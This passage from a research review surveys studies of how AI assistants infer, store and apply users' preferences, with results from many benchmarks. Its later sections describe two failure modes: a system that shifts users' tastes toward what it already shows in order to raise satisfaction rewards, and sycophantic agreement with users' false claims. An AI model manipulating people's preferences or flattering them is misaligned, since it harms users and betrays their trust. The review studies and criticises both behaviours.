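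More encouragingly, Zhang and Ma report that the pattern of a twin's answers across questions matched the person's pattern fairly well. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some questions get high answers from nearly everyone, so a model that predicts the average answer to each question would also match most people's patterns.

More data helps mainly when it is relevant. Zhang and Ma's twins predicted personality scores nearly as well from a selection of closely related answers as from the full record. In Ahn and colleagues' tests, the twins recovered far more about individuals on questions about policy support than on other questions.

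The records contained some useful information that the language models failed to extract. An ordinary statistical model, given the same records used for the twins' descriptions, scored 15.4% on Ahn and colleagues' measure, compared with 5.3% for the twins. The statistical model had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the question being predicted. Conventional recommenders share this advantage, which may be one reason written profiles so often fail to beat learned vectors. Training a language model on people's answers reduced the amount of question-specific information it recovered.

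### Preferences that hold only in some situations

Even an accurate description of a person can lead to a wrong prediction if what they want depends on the situation. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can infer such preferences from past conversations. In one example, a researcher uses a chatbot to improve papers written with different colleagues. The researcher wants papers with Dr Chen to focus on classical methods, because the two have disagreed about this before, and papers with Dr Park to embrace computational ones. The researcher never states these rules, but their complaints about the chatbot's drafts reveal them.

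CUPID contains 756 such histories, each with eight past conversations and a new request. The model has to state the unspoken preference that applies to the new request. In a third of the histories, the person has a conflicting preference in another situation, and in another third, they used to want the opposite in the same situation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the people, their preferences, and both sides of the conversations. Human annotators then checked that the conversations revealed the preferences, and the researchers revised about 9% of the histories.

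To score a guess, GPT-4o splits the real preference and the guessed one into separate requirements and compares them. A full match earns 1 and a partial match 0.5. Precision is the share of the guessed requirements that are right, and recall is the share of the real requirements that the guess covers. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

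Suppose someone wants instructions with numbered steps, very small steps, and a check after each section. The model predicts numbered steps, occasional checks, a friendly tone, and diagrams. The numbered steps score 1 point and the occasional checks score 0.5. Precision is 1.5 out of 4, or 37.5%, and recall is 1.5 out of 3, or 50%, which gives an F1 of 43%. A model can't get a high F1 by predicting everything, because wrong predictions lower precision.

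That made-up guess would have been about average for GPT-4o. The table shows F1 scores for five of the ten models, first with all eight past conversations and then with only the relevant ones.

| Model | All conversations | Relevant ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 49.2% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 65.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6% | 52.5% |

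No model reached 60% when given the full history. The simulated people had clearly defined preferences, so human inconsistency doesn't explain the errors. Much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant conversations, but even when given only those, the best model fell well short of a perfect score.

Kim and colleagues read 50 of the worst guesses from each of two models and sorted the errors into four types.

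| Error | What the model did | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | Applied a preference from a different situation | 86% | 40% |
| Shallow inference | Repeated the request or relied on common sense | 10% | 50% |
| Vagueness | Found a relevant preference but left out the specifics | 2% | 6% |
| Invention | Stated a preference without clear evidence | 2% | 4% |

Llama often did not use the history, whereas DeepSeek-R1 used the wrong part of it. In the researcher's case, a model using the wrong context might recommend computational methods for a paper with Dr Chen. Such an error may be harder to catch than a shallow guess because a real conversation seems to support it.

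Most models predicted a person's preferences more accurately when the person had changed their mind, which surprised the researchers. This is probably because models give more weight to recent conversations, and the current preference usually appeared near the end of these histories. Models that do this would be less accurate if the relevant conversation happened months ago.

The models did much better when the researchers supplied the correct preference, with responses scoring between 7.4 and 9.7 out of 10 for satisfying it. Summarising each past conversation beforehand raised Mistral's F1 by 13 points but did little for the strongest models, and precision stayed low.

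### What newer models can do

*PairPref* (2026) tested newer models than CUPID did, using pairs of situations in which a known preference should affect one answer but not the other. When models chose between ready-made replies, they got both situations right for 24% to 66% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, the range was 4% to 18%, though the scoring was different. They usually used the preference in both situations. For example, Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply for a coffee lover who could afford only the self-serve urn, but its own answer began "Skip the urn" and suggested another shop.

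For *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 42 people logged their meals, work, shopping and entertainment for four to six weeks and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers then had 54 models predict the answers. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

The models averaged 34.8% with no information about the person, presumably by picking common answers. The full log raised the average to 47.2%, and a written persona added only 3.5 points more. The best model scored 55.0% from the log alone. GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2%, but it also had the persona and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers.

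These figures are probably a little too high. A language model generated about half the events in each log, planting behavioural clues based on the survey. Removing these events from the full log lowered four models' scores by 2 to 11 points. However, Zhang and colleagues treat 100% as the ceiling because the answers are the participants' own. They didn't ask the questions twice, so some of the models' misses may be on questions that the participants would have answered differently the second time.

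The same applies to *AttuneBench* (2026), in which eleven models predicted which chatbot responses people preferred. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, predicted the preferred response in 64.6% of pairs. This may not be far below the highest achievable accuracy if these people were as inconsistent as the ten who repeated their judgements. Five models did much worse, and on average their rankings correlated slightly negatively with people's.

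### How much people differ over the same answer

If everyone liked the same responses, predicting the average would be enough. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how far this is from true. They used 128,317 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers. Their statistical model gives each answer a value $V$ for each person, based on features such as accuracy, length and formatting. If the person doesn't reject both answers, the chance that they pick A over B is:

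$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

A table adds 0.16 to an answer's value for the average person, who would therefore pick an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time. But tastes vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Someone who likes tables one standard deviation more than average would pick the answer with the table 72% of the time, and someone who likes them one standard deviation less would pick it 35% of the time. 42% of people would rather not have the table.

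People mildly like emoji on average, but 46% dislike them. They agree more about length, and only 9% prefer shorter answers. Accuracy matters most on average, although an estimated 16% of people give it no weight. Some of that 16% may reflect mistakes by the language model that graded accuracy.

The choices are also noisy. The average person would pick a perfectly accurate answer over one that scored 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time, even if the answers were otherwise the same. A single vote therefore reveals little about someone's taste. (Some of this noise may be preferences that the statistical model doesn't include.)

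To estimate how much it helps to know a person's tastes, the researchers simulated users and picked the best of ten models' answers for each one. Answers chosen to suit the average person beat those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user, 54% of the time. Answers chosen to suit the individual won 65% of the time, or 60% when the individual's tastes were learned from only 40 past choices.

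When Gemini's instructions included the user's tastes, such as a preference for concise answers or tables, its responses won 68% of the time. Much of that gain came from adding links for users who like them, and the statistical model scores a response higher for including a link whether or not the link works.

The researchers scored all of these personalised answers with their own estimates, so no real person judged them. Fradkin and colleagues also can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in what one person wants, because Arena rarely links votes by the same person on different days. If many of the people who reject tables today would welcome them tomorrow, a profile based on their past choices is less useful than these results suggest.

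### Training a model to describe people better

The model that writes the description also matters, as it did with the music profiles. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), GPT-5.4 made choices on people's behalf. Its choices matched theirs 71% of the time when GPT had written the prompts and 74% when Claude had.

In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write better descriptions of users. The model reads a conversation between a person and a chatbot, then describes what the person was trying to do and how they behaved. Using that description, a second model plays the person in a new conversation. A judge compares the new conversation with the original and explains what the description missed. The first model rewrites the description using this feedback and is trained to produce the improved version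 on its first attempt.

One model wrote descriptions of real people, and another used them to simulate those people. The simulated users scored 3.41 out of 10 for behaving like the real person before the first model was trained, and 4.95 afterwards. With descriptions by the much larger GPT-5.5, they scored 3.90. The trained model replaced labels such as "goal-oriented" with habits that another model could copy, such as adding requirements one at a time instead of listing them at the start.

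This test was fairly easy because each description came from the conversation that the simulated user had to recreate. Mehri and colleagues also used descriptions of a person's behaviour in one conversation to simulate that person in another. This worked modestly better than using a stranger's description. Even a stranger's description made the simulation more realistic than using none, so part of the gain came from sounding like a real person in general.

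The descriptions captured some information specific to each person. GPT-5.4 mini was given one conversation and had to pick which of four others was by the same person. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model was right 44% of the time using the conversations themselves, 39% using the untrained model's descriptions, and 51% using the trained model's. Mehri and colleagues warn that such descriptions could also help someone link conversations that a person wanted to keep separate.

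A related method tests explanations of single actions. If someone orders orange juice at a café, "I was thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit the order, but only the second helps predict their next order. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) had a model write several explanations for something a person said, then kept the one from which another model could best reconstruct the person's words.

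They tried this on eight people, including two US Supreme Court justices and two British prime ministers. Excluding ties, predictions based on the selected explanations beat those based on ordinary ones 54.7% of the time, and training a model to write such explanations raised this to as much as 70%. Zhu and colleagues caution that a good prediction doesn't prove the explanation is right, which is also true of value profiles. Someone who always orders orange juice at a café may like it, or may order it because it's the only drink there without caffeine, and the two explanations would lead to different predictions at another café.

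## When preferences change

A profile that predicts a person's preferences well may become inaccurate within months. Suppose a news app has recorded a reader's ban on true crime, but the reader has lately been opening murder stories. The reader's preferences may have changed, perhaps because they have started a criminology course. Or the reader may want the same things as before, but the app may have changed "nothing about true crime" to "prefers science to crime" when it last shortened the profile, so crime stories came back and the reader opened a few. The app may also have changed the reader's preferences by putting a murder story at the top of the page every evening until they came to enjoy them.

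All of these cause preference drift and produce similar clicks, but they need different remedies. The criminology student needs a new profile, while the reader with the garbled notes needs the old one back. If the app created the taste, neither remedy is clearly right, because updating the profile leaves the app's influence in place and restoring the old one overrides what the reader now enjoys.

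### Life events that imply a new preference

People often mention a change in their lives without mentioning what it does to their preferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make that connection. In one example, a restaurant owner turns to a chatbot after a breakup and likes being comforted with stories and vivid imagery. Over the next two months, her restaurant has a fire, then she wins a national heritage award, and by November she prefers step-by-step plans. The day before a radio debate in December, she asks for "a confidence jolt", and the model must choose among five replies. The correct reply is a three-step plan, while an inspiring story would suit her old preference.

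The 360 people in the test are simulated. A program sets when each person's preferences change, and language models write six months of conversations to match. The conversations mention each life event without stating the new preference, though later conversations sometimes reveal it.

To decide how often events should change preferences, the researchers surveyed 160 real people seven times over 13 weeks. Each person named something new they planned to do, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement is probably ordinary inconsistency, which the estimate doesn't subtract. Most events had no such effect, so an assistant that assumed new tastes after every event would usually be wrong.

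The 25 models in the main test averaged 26.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%. Ten did worse than guessing, which was possible because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history.

When models gave a wrong answer about a changed preference, they picked the reply that suited the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. The difference is small and comes almost entirely from questions written by OpenAI's o3, where the rate was 38.2%. On questions written by two other models, it was 25.7% and 24.6%. Li and colleagues take the overall difference as a sign that models hold on to outdated preferences, but the 25 models did nearly as badly on preferences that had never changed (27.9% correct, against 25.1% for changed ones). Most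 of their errors therefore seem to come from the general difficulty of finding and applying a preference in a very long history.

A follow-up with two newer models and 200 questions is better evidence of a problem with change itself.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

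Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help the models, but adding a sentence that stated the new preference did. The models had trouble inferring the change even from the relevant conversations alone. Applying the new preference was difficult too, since GPT-6 Astra still missed about half the questions after being told what it was.

Most of the preference changes in the test make sense to people. Three annotators read what the person had said about the event and chose the new preference from a list of five, and the majority agreed with the intended answer for 52 of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models', since they knew the old preference and didn't have to search for the event. Still, a fire might make one person want plans and another want comfort. An assistant could ask after a fire or a new job whether the person still wants the same kind of help, but this test didn't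 allow that.

### Interests that fade or expire

Many changes happen without a single event causing them. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, looked for gradual change in more than a million records of what people liked, watched or skipped on social media over 30 days. Of the 1,554 sustained patterns of interest they classified, 77% were reinforced, meaning that the user kept coming back to the interest. Another 13% were fading, and 8% were emerging. About 1% were bursty, with a short spike of attention, as when someone looks at nothing but cruises for a few days.

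A system can rely on a reinforced interest, but it should give a fading one less weight and keep a burst of interest out of the permanent profile unless it returns. An emerging interest is harder to handle because it looks much like a burst at first.

The percentages are only a rough guide to how real people change. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and draws each simulated user's history from the pool. So when a simulated user's interest seems to fade, the cause may partly be the mixing of different people's histories. Like any click data, the records also depend on what the feed showed.

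Jiang and colleagues then tested whether assistants stop using a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car, after it has expired. A language model graded each answer and recorded whether the answer relied on the expired interest. The best system, GPT-5.5 using its own summary of the user's history, scored 79.9%, but 25.7% of its answers relied on the expired interest.

If every outdated answer had scored zero, the highest possible score would have been 74.3%. The actual score was 79.9%, so some outdated answers must have earned credit, presumably because they suited the user in other ways. A developer who looked only at the 79.9% would not learn that about one answer in four was outdated.

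Expiry dates, like the three-day limit on Dear Algo requests, would prevent some of these mistakes. They work better for an interest in a cruise, which has a date, than for a hobby that may or may not last.

### How an assistant stores a changing person

An assistant can use a long history in several ways. The simplest is to put the whole history in the prompt with every request. Another is retrieval, in which the system cuts the history into passages, embeds each one, and adds only the passages closest to the current request. A third is to have a language model keep a summary and rewrite it whenever new conversations or orders arrive. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs on tasks such as ordering food and booking travel for 56 simulated users, whose preferences changed about 48 times each on average.

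One of the users is a 26-year-old woman in Jinzhou, China. She used to order spicy food but switched to light Cantonese dishes in March 2027. (The simulated histories run into the future.) That summer she said she loved durian, and late in the year she stopped eating pork. Her rule of ordering deliveries only from shops rated 4.3 or higher hasn't changed.

In September she asks for a bowl of room-temperature Cantonese sweet soup, delivered to her home. She doesn't mention durian or ratings. Two shops sell the same durian soup, one rated 5.0 for 26 yuan and the other rated 4.0 for 24 yuan.

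When the prompt includes her whole history, it shows that all her past orders came from shops rated 4.3 or higher, and the model picks the higher-rated shop. The rewritten summary calls her a "durian fiend" and states the rating rule, so the model picks the same shop. Retrieval, which searches for passages similar to a request for sweet soup, returns one about durian but none that states the rule, and the model orders from the shop rated 4.0 without checking its rating.

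Retrieval also handled her change of diet badly. In June, three months after she had given up spicy food, the closest passages were orders for hotpot and sour-and-spicy noodles from 2026. In December, the retrieved passages included old orders for pork-trotter hotpot but not her decision to avoid pork. An embedding represents what a passage is about, and a passage about a food she has given up is still about food. By December, the summary had recorded both changes.

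Chen and colleagues chose these requests because the three designs behaved differently on them, so the requests help explain the failures but don't show how common those failures are. The table gives broader results. Its second row shows the average grade from the test of expired interests, and the other rows show the share of tasks completed or questions answered correctly.

| Test and model | Whole history | Summary | Retrieval |
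|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering and booking, Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Expired interests, GPT-5.5 | 73.1% | 79.9% | 56.9% |
| Life events, Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.1% | not tested | 40.3–42.2% |
| Life events, Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5% | 42.0% | not tested |

Retrieval came last in every test that included it. In the test of expired interests, 51.4% of its answers used the outdated interest, twice the rate for the summary. In the test of life events, a keyword search found the conversation containing the event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% expected from picking passages at random. The search did poorly because a conversation about a new job, for example, doesn't resemble a question about how to calm someone's nerves.

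Summaries did well on expired interests, perhaps because a summary can drop an interest once it is over, whereas the whole history still contains every mention of it. They did less well on life events, where the model writing the summary had to recognise what an event implied months before anyone asked. It often didn't, even though the researchers gave it only the relevant conversations and told it to record changed preferences.

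In tests by Jiang and colleagues, reading the whole history also took over 400,000 tokens per request, compared with roughly 3,000 to 5,000 with a summary or retrieval. Weaker models sometimes did better with a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, completed 37.8% of the ordering and booking tasks with a summary and 33.1% with the whole history.

None of the designs fully solves the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave the models each user's correct, current preferences, even the best model family averaged only 52.7%.

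### When the notes go wrong

Rewriting a summary is also the easiest way for the notes to become wrong when the person hasn't changed. Jiang and colleagues found that each update dropped or reworded about 14.4% of the lines. If updates affected lines at random, only about a fifth would keep their original wording after ten updates. But with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 83.1% of the facts that had entered the summary were still there at the end in some form. That share fell to 63.2% when the limit was halved and rose to 90.8% when it was doubled.

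Some of the lost facts were probably out of date anyway. But rewording can also do damage, for example by turning a ban into a mild preference. If a ban on true crime is dropped, the new summary looks the same as that of someone who never minded the genre. A larger limit helps, but it would be safer to separate stated from inferred preferences, as Radlinski and colleagues suggested, and copy the stated ones unchanged into every new version.

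### Changing a request partway through a conversation

What someone wants can also change within minutes, and a model can lose track of that too. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned existing test problems into conversations where the user adds details, revises them, or switches to a related task before reaching the original problem. For example, someone might ask for a restaurant in New York, add that they are vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table. By the last message, the model has all the information a single complete request would contain, so any loss of accuracy comes from the earlier conversation.

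The main test made each kind of change twice. The table shows how GPT-5.5 did.

| Task | One complete request | After six changes |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 71.0% |
| Search | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Coding | 86.0% | 80.0% |

On maths, adding or revising details did little harm by itself, with scores of 96.0% and 97.0% respectively, while switching tasks twice lowered the score to 87.5%. After a switch, the model has to drop some of what the user said and keep the rest, which is harder than replacing one detail with another. But on search tasks, adding details one at a time did the most harm, though that test had only 100 problems.

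Part of the difficulty is that models can lose track of what the user currently wants. GPT-5.1 correctly stated the current request 82% of the time after two switches, compared with 96% after two revisions. Restating the full request at every turn helped somewhat. On database queries with two switches, it raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% for a single request. Old instructions seem to distract the model even when the current request is restated in full. For a long task, starting a new conversation with one complete request may therefore work better than making another correction in the old conversation.

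These tests concern instructions more than tastes, but a system can also follow a change of taste by learning from people's reactions. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), a student's preference switched partway through a lesson, and satisfaction recovered on the first turn when the system could respond to the switch. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) used people's replies to keep training the model. When a user's preference reversed, the model unlearned its earlier behaviour and learned the newly preferred one.

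### When the system changes the person

A drawback of learning from reactions is that they improve not only when the system gives people what they want, but also when people's preferences shift toward what it already gives them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a general problem with existing methods for aligning AI, which treat preferences as fixed. If preferences change and the system can influence them, these methods may reward the system for changing people in ways they would not want. The paper offers a mathematical framework that represents both the changes and the system's influence on them.

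An invented example shows how the incentive arises. Good long science articles are scarce, so a reader who wants them gets 0.6 units of satisfaction a day from the app. Celebrity videos are plentiful. The reader gets 0.3 units a day from them at first, but after three days of seeing little else, the reader develops a taste for them and gets 0.9.

| What the app shows | Days 1–3 | Days 4–10 | Ten-day total | Total by the reader's original tastes |
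|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science articles | 0.6 a day | 0.6 a day | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Celebrity videos | 0.3 a day | 0.9 a day | 7.2 | 3.0 |

Training that rewards total satisfaction over ten days will favour the celebrity videos, even if nobody intends this and the app has no concept of manipulation. The app's satisfaction figures would be high, and a profile updated from the reader's behaviour would correctly record that they like celebrity videos.

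One response is to make the system plan less far ahead. In the example, the videos catch up with the articles only on day six, so a system that counted only the next five days would not favor them. The 2024 paper finds that the choice of time horizon may partly help. But if the videos were more enjoyable from the first day, a short-sighted system would still show them, and the reader's tastes would shift as a side effect. Such a system would also pass over anything that takes time to enjoy, such as learning a language.

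Another reply is to judge the result by the reader's original tastes, which clearly favors the articles. But the same rule would count against an app that helped someone discover opera. Judging by the reader's final tastes has the opposite problem, because any change that succeeds would count as good. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. It finds that all eight either risk causing unwanted influence or are too cautious, and suggests that there may be no straightforward solution.

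*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting a system's influence on preferences instead of trying to eliminate it. It compares the preferences a person would be expected to have under two policies, such as the actual system and a more neutral one. The system has a budget for the total difference over a period and a cap on how far it can shift preferences in one step. Suppose a reader would choose celebrity videos 20% of the time after a month with a chronological feed, but 50% after a month with the personalised one. The difference of 30 percentage points would exceed a budget of 10.

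Nobody can observe the same reader living through both months. A service could randomly assign people to the two feeds, but that would show only the average effect, not the effect on any one person. The service would also have to decide what counts as neutral, since a chronological feed shapes tastes too. And the budget would treat a shift toward opera the same as a shift toward celebrity videos, unless it also accounted for whether the change left the person worse off.

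The argument shows that an incentive can exist, but it doesn't show how often language models act on it. The memory tests described above can't measure that, because the people in them have fixed histories that the assistant can't change. Popowski and colleagues' feed interviews provide some evidence of a milder effect, since the recorded preferences came partly from the model's suggestions. But that model wasn't rewarded for influencing people, and its suggestions may only have put existing wishes into words.

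A written profile can help people notice changes in their preferences. If the app keeps dated versions, a reader can see that "long science articles" in March had become "celebrity videos" by June. But someone who now enjoys the videos may approve of the change because they enjoy them. Asking people beforehand which changes they would welcome would be more informative. If a reader wrote in March that they would like to get into opera and didn't want to get hooked on short videos, the app would have a way to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

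## Known preferences that are used wrongly

An assistant can have an accurate, current record of a person's preferences and still use it badly. It may bring up a user's love of parties when they want a present for their cat, or agree with a false claim because the claim fits what it knows about them. It may also recall a peanut allergy when asked, then recommend pad thai. Improving the record would help with outdated preferences and wrong guesses, but it wouldn't be enough to prevent these failures.

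### Remembering a preference without using it

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gave 16 systems the chat histories of 50 simulated people and tested each of 1,000 preferences twice. One test asked about the preference directly, as in "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other test gave the system a task that the preference should affect, such as suggesting a place and a packing list for a spring picnic, without mentioning the preference. The two tests ran in separate sessions, so the direct question couldn't remind the system of the allergy.

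GPT-5 graded both. For the picnic, it compared the system's answer with one that the same model wrote without any memory, and the system passed if its answer took better account of the allergy. The researchers then calculated how many of the preferences a system could recall also affected its behaviour:

$$\text{utilisation rate} = \frac{\text{preferences recalled and acted on}}{\text{preferences recalled}}$$

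The user revealed each preference in one of three ways. They stated it ("every spring I get hay fever"), mentioned it in passing (for example, by asking for help with an email that refers to their sneezing), or only implied it (for example, by describing watery eyes on windy days and asking for tablets that won't make them sleepy). The table shows the results for two models that had the whole history in the prompt.

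| How the preference came up | GPT-4o: recalled | GPT-4o: utilisation | Gemini 3.1 Flash: recalled | Gemini 3.1 Flash: utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 99.0% | 37.9% | 99.5% | 71.9% |
| Mentioned in passing | 37.2% | 28.5% | 56.1% | 47.1% |
| Implied | 60.7% | 30.0% | 80.9% | 52.2% |

GPT-4o could recall almost every stated preference but acted on little more than a third of them. Across the three conditions, the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet given the whole history, acted on about two thirds of what it recalled. Preferences mentioned in passing were the hardest to recall, probably because the conversation was about something else.

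Mem0, a memory system that extracts separate facts from conversations and stores them, raised the utilisation rate of GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, from 16.3% to 54.6%. The researchers then examined 722 cases in which Mem0 recalled a preference but didn't act on it. Supplying the original conversation fixed 30.7% of them, so in those cases the system had failed to find the right passage. Stating the preference in plain words fixed another 53.0%. In the remaining 16.2%, even the plain statement didn't work.

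This is a good argument for profiles made of short, plain statements. But the researchers knew which preference each task needed, and a real system has to work that out.

Systems were least likely to act on preferences about health, followed by those about therapy and emotions, even though they recalled the therapy preferences best. Connecting hay fever to a picnic takes one more step than connecting a favourite cuisine to a restaurant.

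The test may be too strict when the answer without memory already suits the person, because a system could then fail by doing equally well. But each preference appeared in a single passage with little to contradict it, so Feng, Ma and Chersoni expect a wider gap in real use.

### Using a preference where it doesn't belong

A developer who tried to close that gap by telling the model to use everything it knows about the person would encourage over-personalisation, which models are already prone to.

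*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan et al., 2026) tests whether models can tell when to leave a preference out. For each question, the model had to decide whether to ignore a stored preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. For example, a user's dislike of films over two hours should determine which films the model recommends. When a parent on a high-protein diet asked for vegetable dishes for their child, the model should have ignored the parent's diet, but GPT-4.1 suggested chicken rolls and beef salad.

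Some of these mistakes are just annoying. A user who cares about elegant tableware asked what to pack for a camping trip with their dog, and the packing list included a mini vase for flowers. Others could be dangerous. A user who likes challenging routes asked for ideas for a family outing with a child, and GPT-4.1 suggested hiking on a wild section of the Great Wall.

When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although their prompt included an instruction to consider whether the preference applied. With several preferences at once, people sorted all of them correctly 73% of the time, while the models did so 2% to 6% of the time.

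The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The written answers support this, since Qwen left out the irrelevant preference 46% of the time and the three larger models did so 2% to 7% of the time. But Qwen did worst on the multiple-choice test, which doesn't fit the conclusion.

They attribute this to "attraction bias", a tendency of language models to repeat and build on words and styles already in the prompt. In their example, the stored preference is that the user enjoys a lively home and often organises small reunions. The user wants to buy Valentine's Day gifts for their cat, which has been moody. The researchers marked words in the preference that were unrelated to the cat, such as "reunion" and "lively", and measured how likely the model was to produce each one next. The probabilities were close to zero without the preference in the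 prompt but rose sharply when it was included, and the answer drifted towards a party.

If the bias works this way, a model can't fully ignore a preference once it is in the prompt, so it would be safer to remove irrelevant preferences before the model starts writing. But the cat example alone doesn't show how much of the problem the bias explains.

The researchers' remedy, RP-Reasoner, has the model consider why someone would have asked the question in these words:

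$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m) \; P(i \mid m)$$

Here $i$ is a possible intention, such as wanting an answer that ignores the preference, $q$ is the question and $m$ is the stored memory. The first term on the right is the chance that someone with that intention would phrase the question this way. The second is the chance that someone with these preferences would have that intention. A person who wanted a party for their cat would probably have mentioned guests, so the wording suggests that this person wants an answer that ignores their love of reunions. Language models can't calculate these probabilities reliably, so the method has the model rank the intentions from most to least likely on each term, then picks the one with the lowest total rank.

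With this method, GPT-5 correctly ignored preferences 50% of the time, up from 12%, and still recognised 94% of those that should determine the answer. Feng, Gan and colleagues also report that it fixed about 80% of known bad answers from a commercial assistant. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because on the strictest measure, which requires the right treatment of every preference, an ordinary prompt already handled 48% of these cases correctly, compared with 73% for the new method. Adding a reminder that some preferences might not apply lowered the figure to 13%.

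Unlike the cat owner's preference, the preferences in *PairPref* are always on topic, including that of the coffee lover who could afford only the self-serve urn, so checking for relevance doesn't help. A relevance filter let the preference through in both situations for 98.6% of pairs. In their written answers, the eight models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs.

A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without applying, lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate from 71.0% to 54.0%. The share of pairs in which the model handled both situations well rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. In the multiple-choice version, however, the same prompt made seven of the eight models less likely to use the preference when they should. Discouraging over-personalisation can therefore bring back the first problem, in which the assistant knows a preference but doesn't act on it.

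### When a user's history changes the facts

A user's preferences are relevant to whether they will like a film, but not to who directed it. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make this distinction. They paired each of 500 users' chat histories with a question that needed the history and a factual question on a similar subject that the history couldn't answer. Three small open models, each personalised in four ways, answered between 8.8% and 40.4% of the factual questions correctly.

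Those scores are very low, but the prompts may partly explain them. They told the models to answer "based on the relevant chat history", which didn't contain the answer. A model that followed this instruction and replied that the history didn't cover the question would have been marked wrong. A test that varied how much history the prompt included gives better evidence. Accuracy fell substantially as the history got longer, which the instruction alone wouldn't explain.

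The researchers also had small models act as students and learn facts from larger models acting as teachers. Students with personalised teachers scored 10.5% lower on average than students with ordinary ones. But the ordinary teachers had instructions to explain things step by step to a beginner, while the personalised ones had to answer concisely from the chat history. That difference could account for much of the gap.

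The proposed correction changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. At one of the later layers, let $h$ be the activations with the history in the prompt, and let $v$ be the change that the history caused. A small classifier estimates $p$, the probability that the history is distorting a factual answer. The system then adjusts the activations:

$$\tilde{h} = \begin{cases} h - v & \text{if } p \ge \tau \\ h + \gamma\,(p - 0.5)\,s & \text{if } p < \tau \end{cases}$$

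The vector $s$ points from activations typical of personal answers towards those typical of factual answers. The threshold $\tau$ and strength $\gamma$ were set to 0.5 and 3 for the Llama model. At $p = 0.8$, the system entirely removes the history's effect at that layer. At $p = 0.2$, it adds $-0.9s$, which makes the model rely more on the history.

This raised factual accuracy to between 58.0% and 85.2%, while accuracy on the personal questions fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The factual gain suggests that the models already contained many of the answers. However, the classifier was trained on the same two kinds of question that the test used, so it may mostly be distinguishing trivia from questions about the user. Some questions need both facts and the user's history, such as which hay fever tablets are safe with their other medicines. The method also requires access to the model's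 internals, so outside developers can't add it to a closed model.

### Agreeing when the user is wrong

Giving a model information about a user can also encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user instead of telling the truth. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as sycophantic only when the model went along with something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They looked for the cause in the human ratings that developers use to train models, the automatic judges that can replace human raters, and the profiles that assistants receive about their users.

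The ratings gave only weak support to the common theory that models flatter people because human raters reward flattery. In three datasets, raters chose the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but most commonly the two answers were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user deserved agreement.

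The exceptions depended on who was rating. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset whose raters were recruited in five countries to capture a range of values, raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer to such claims.

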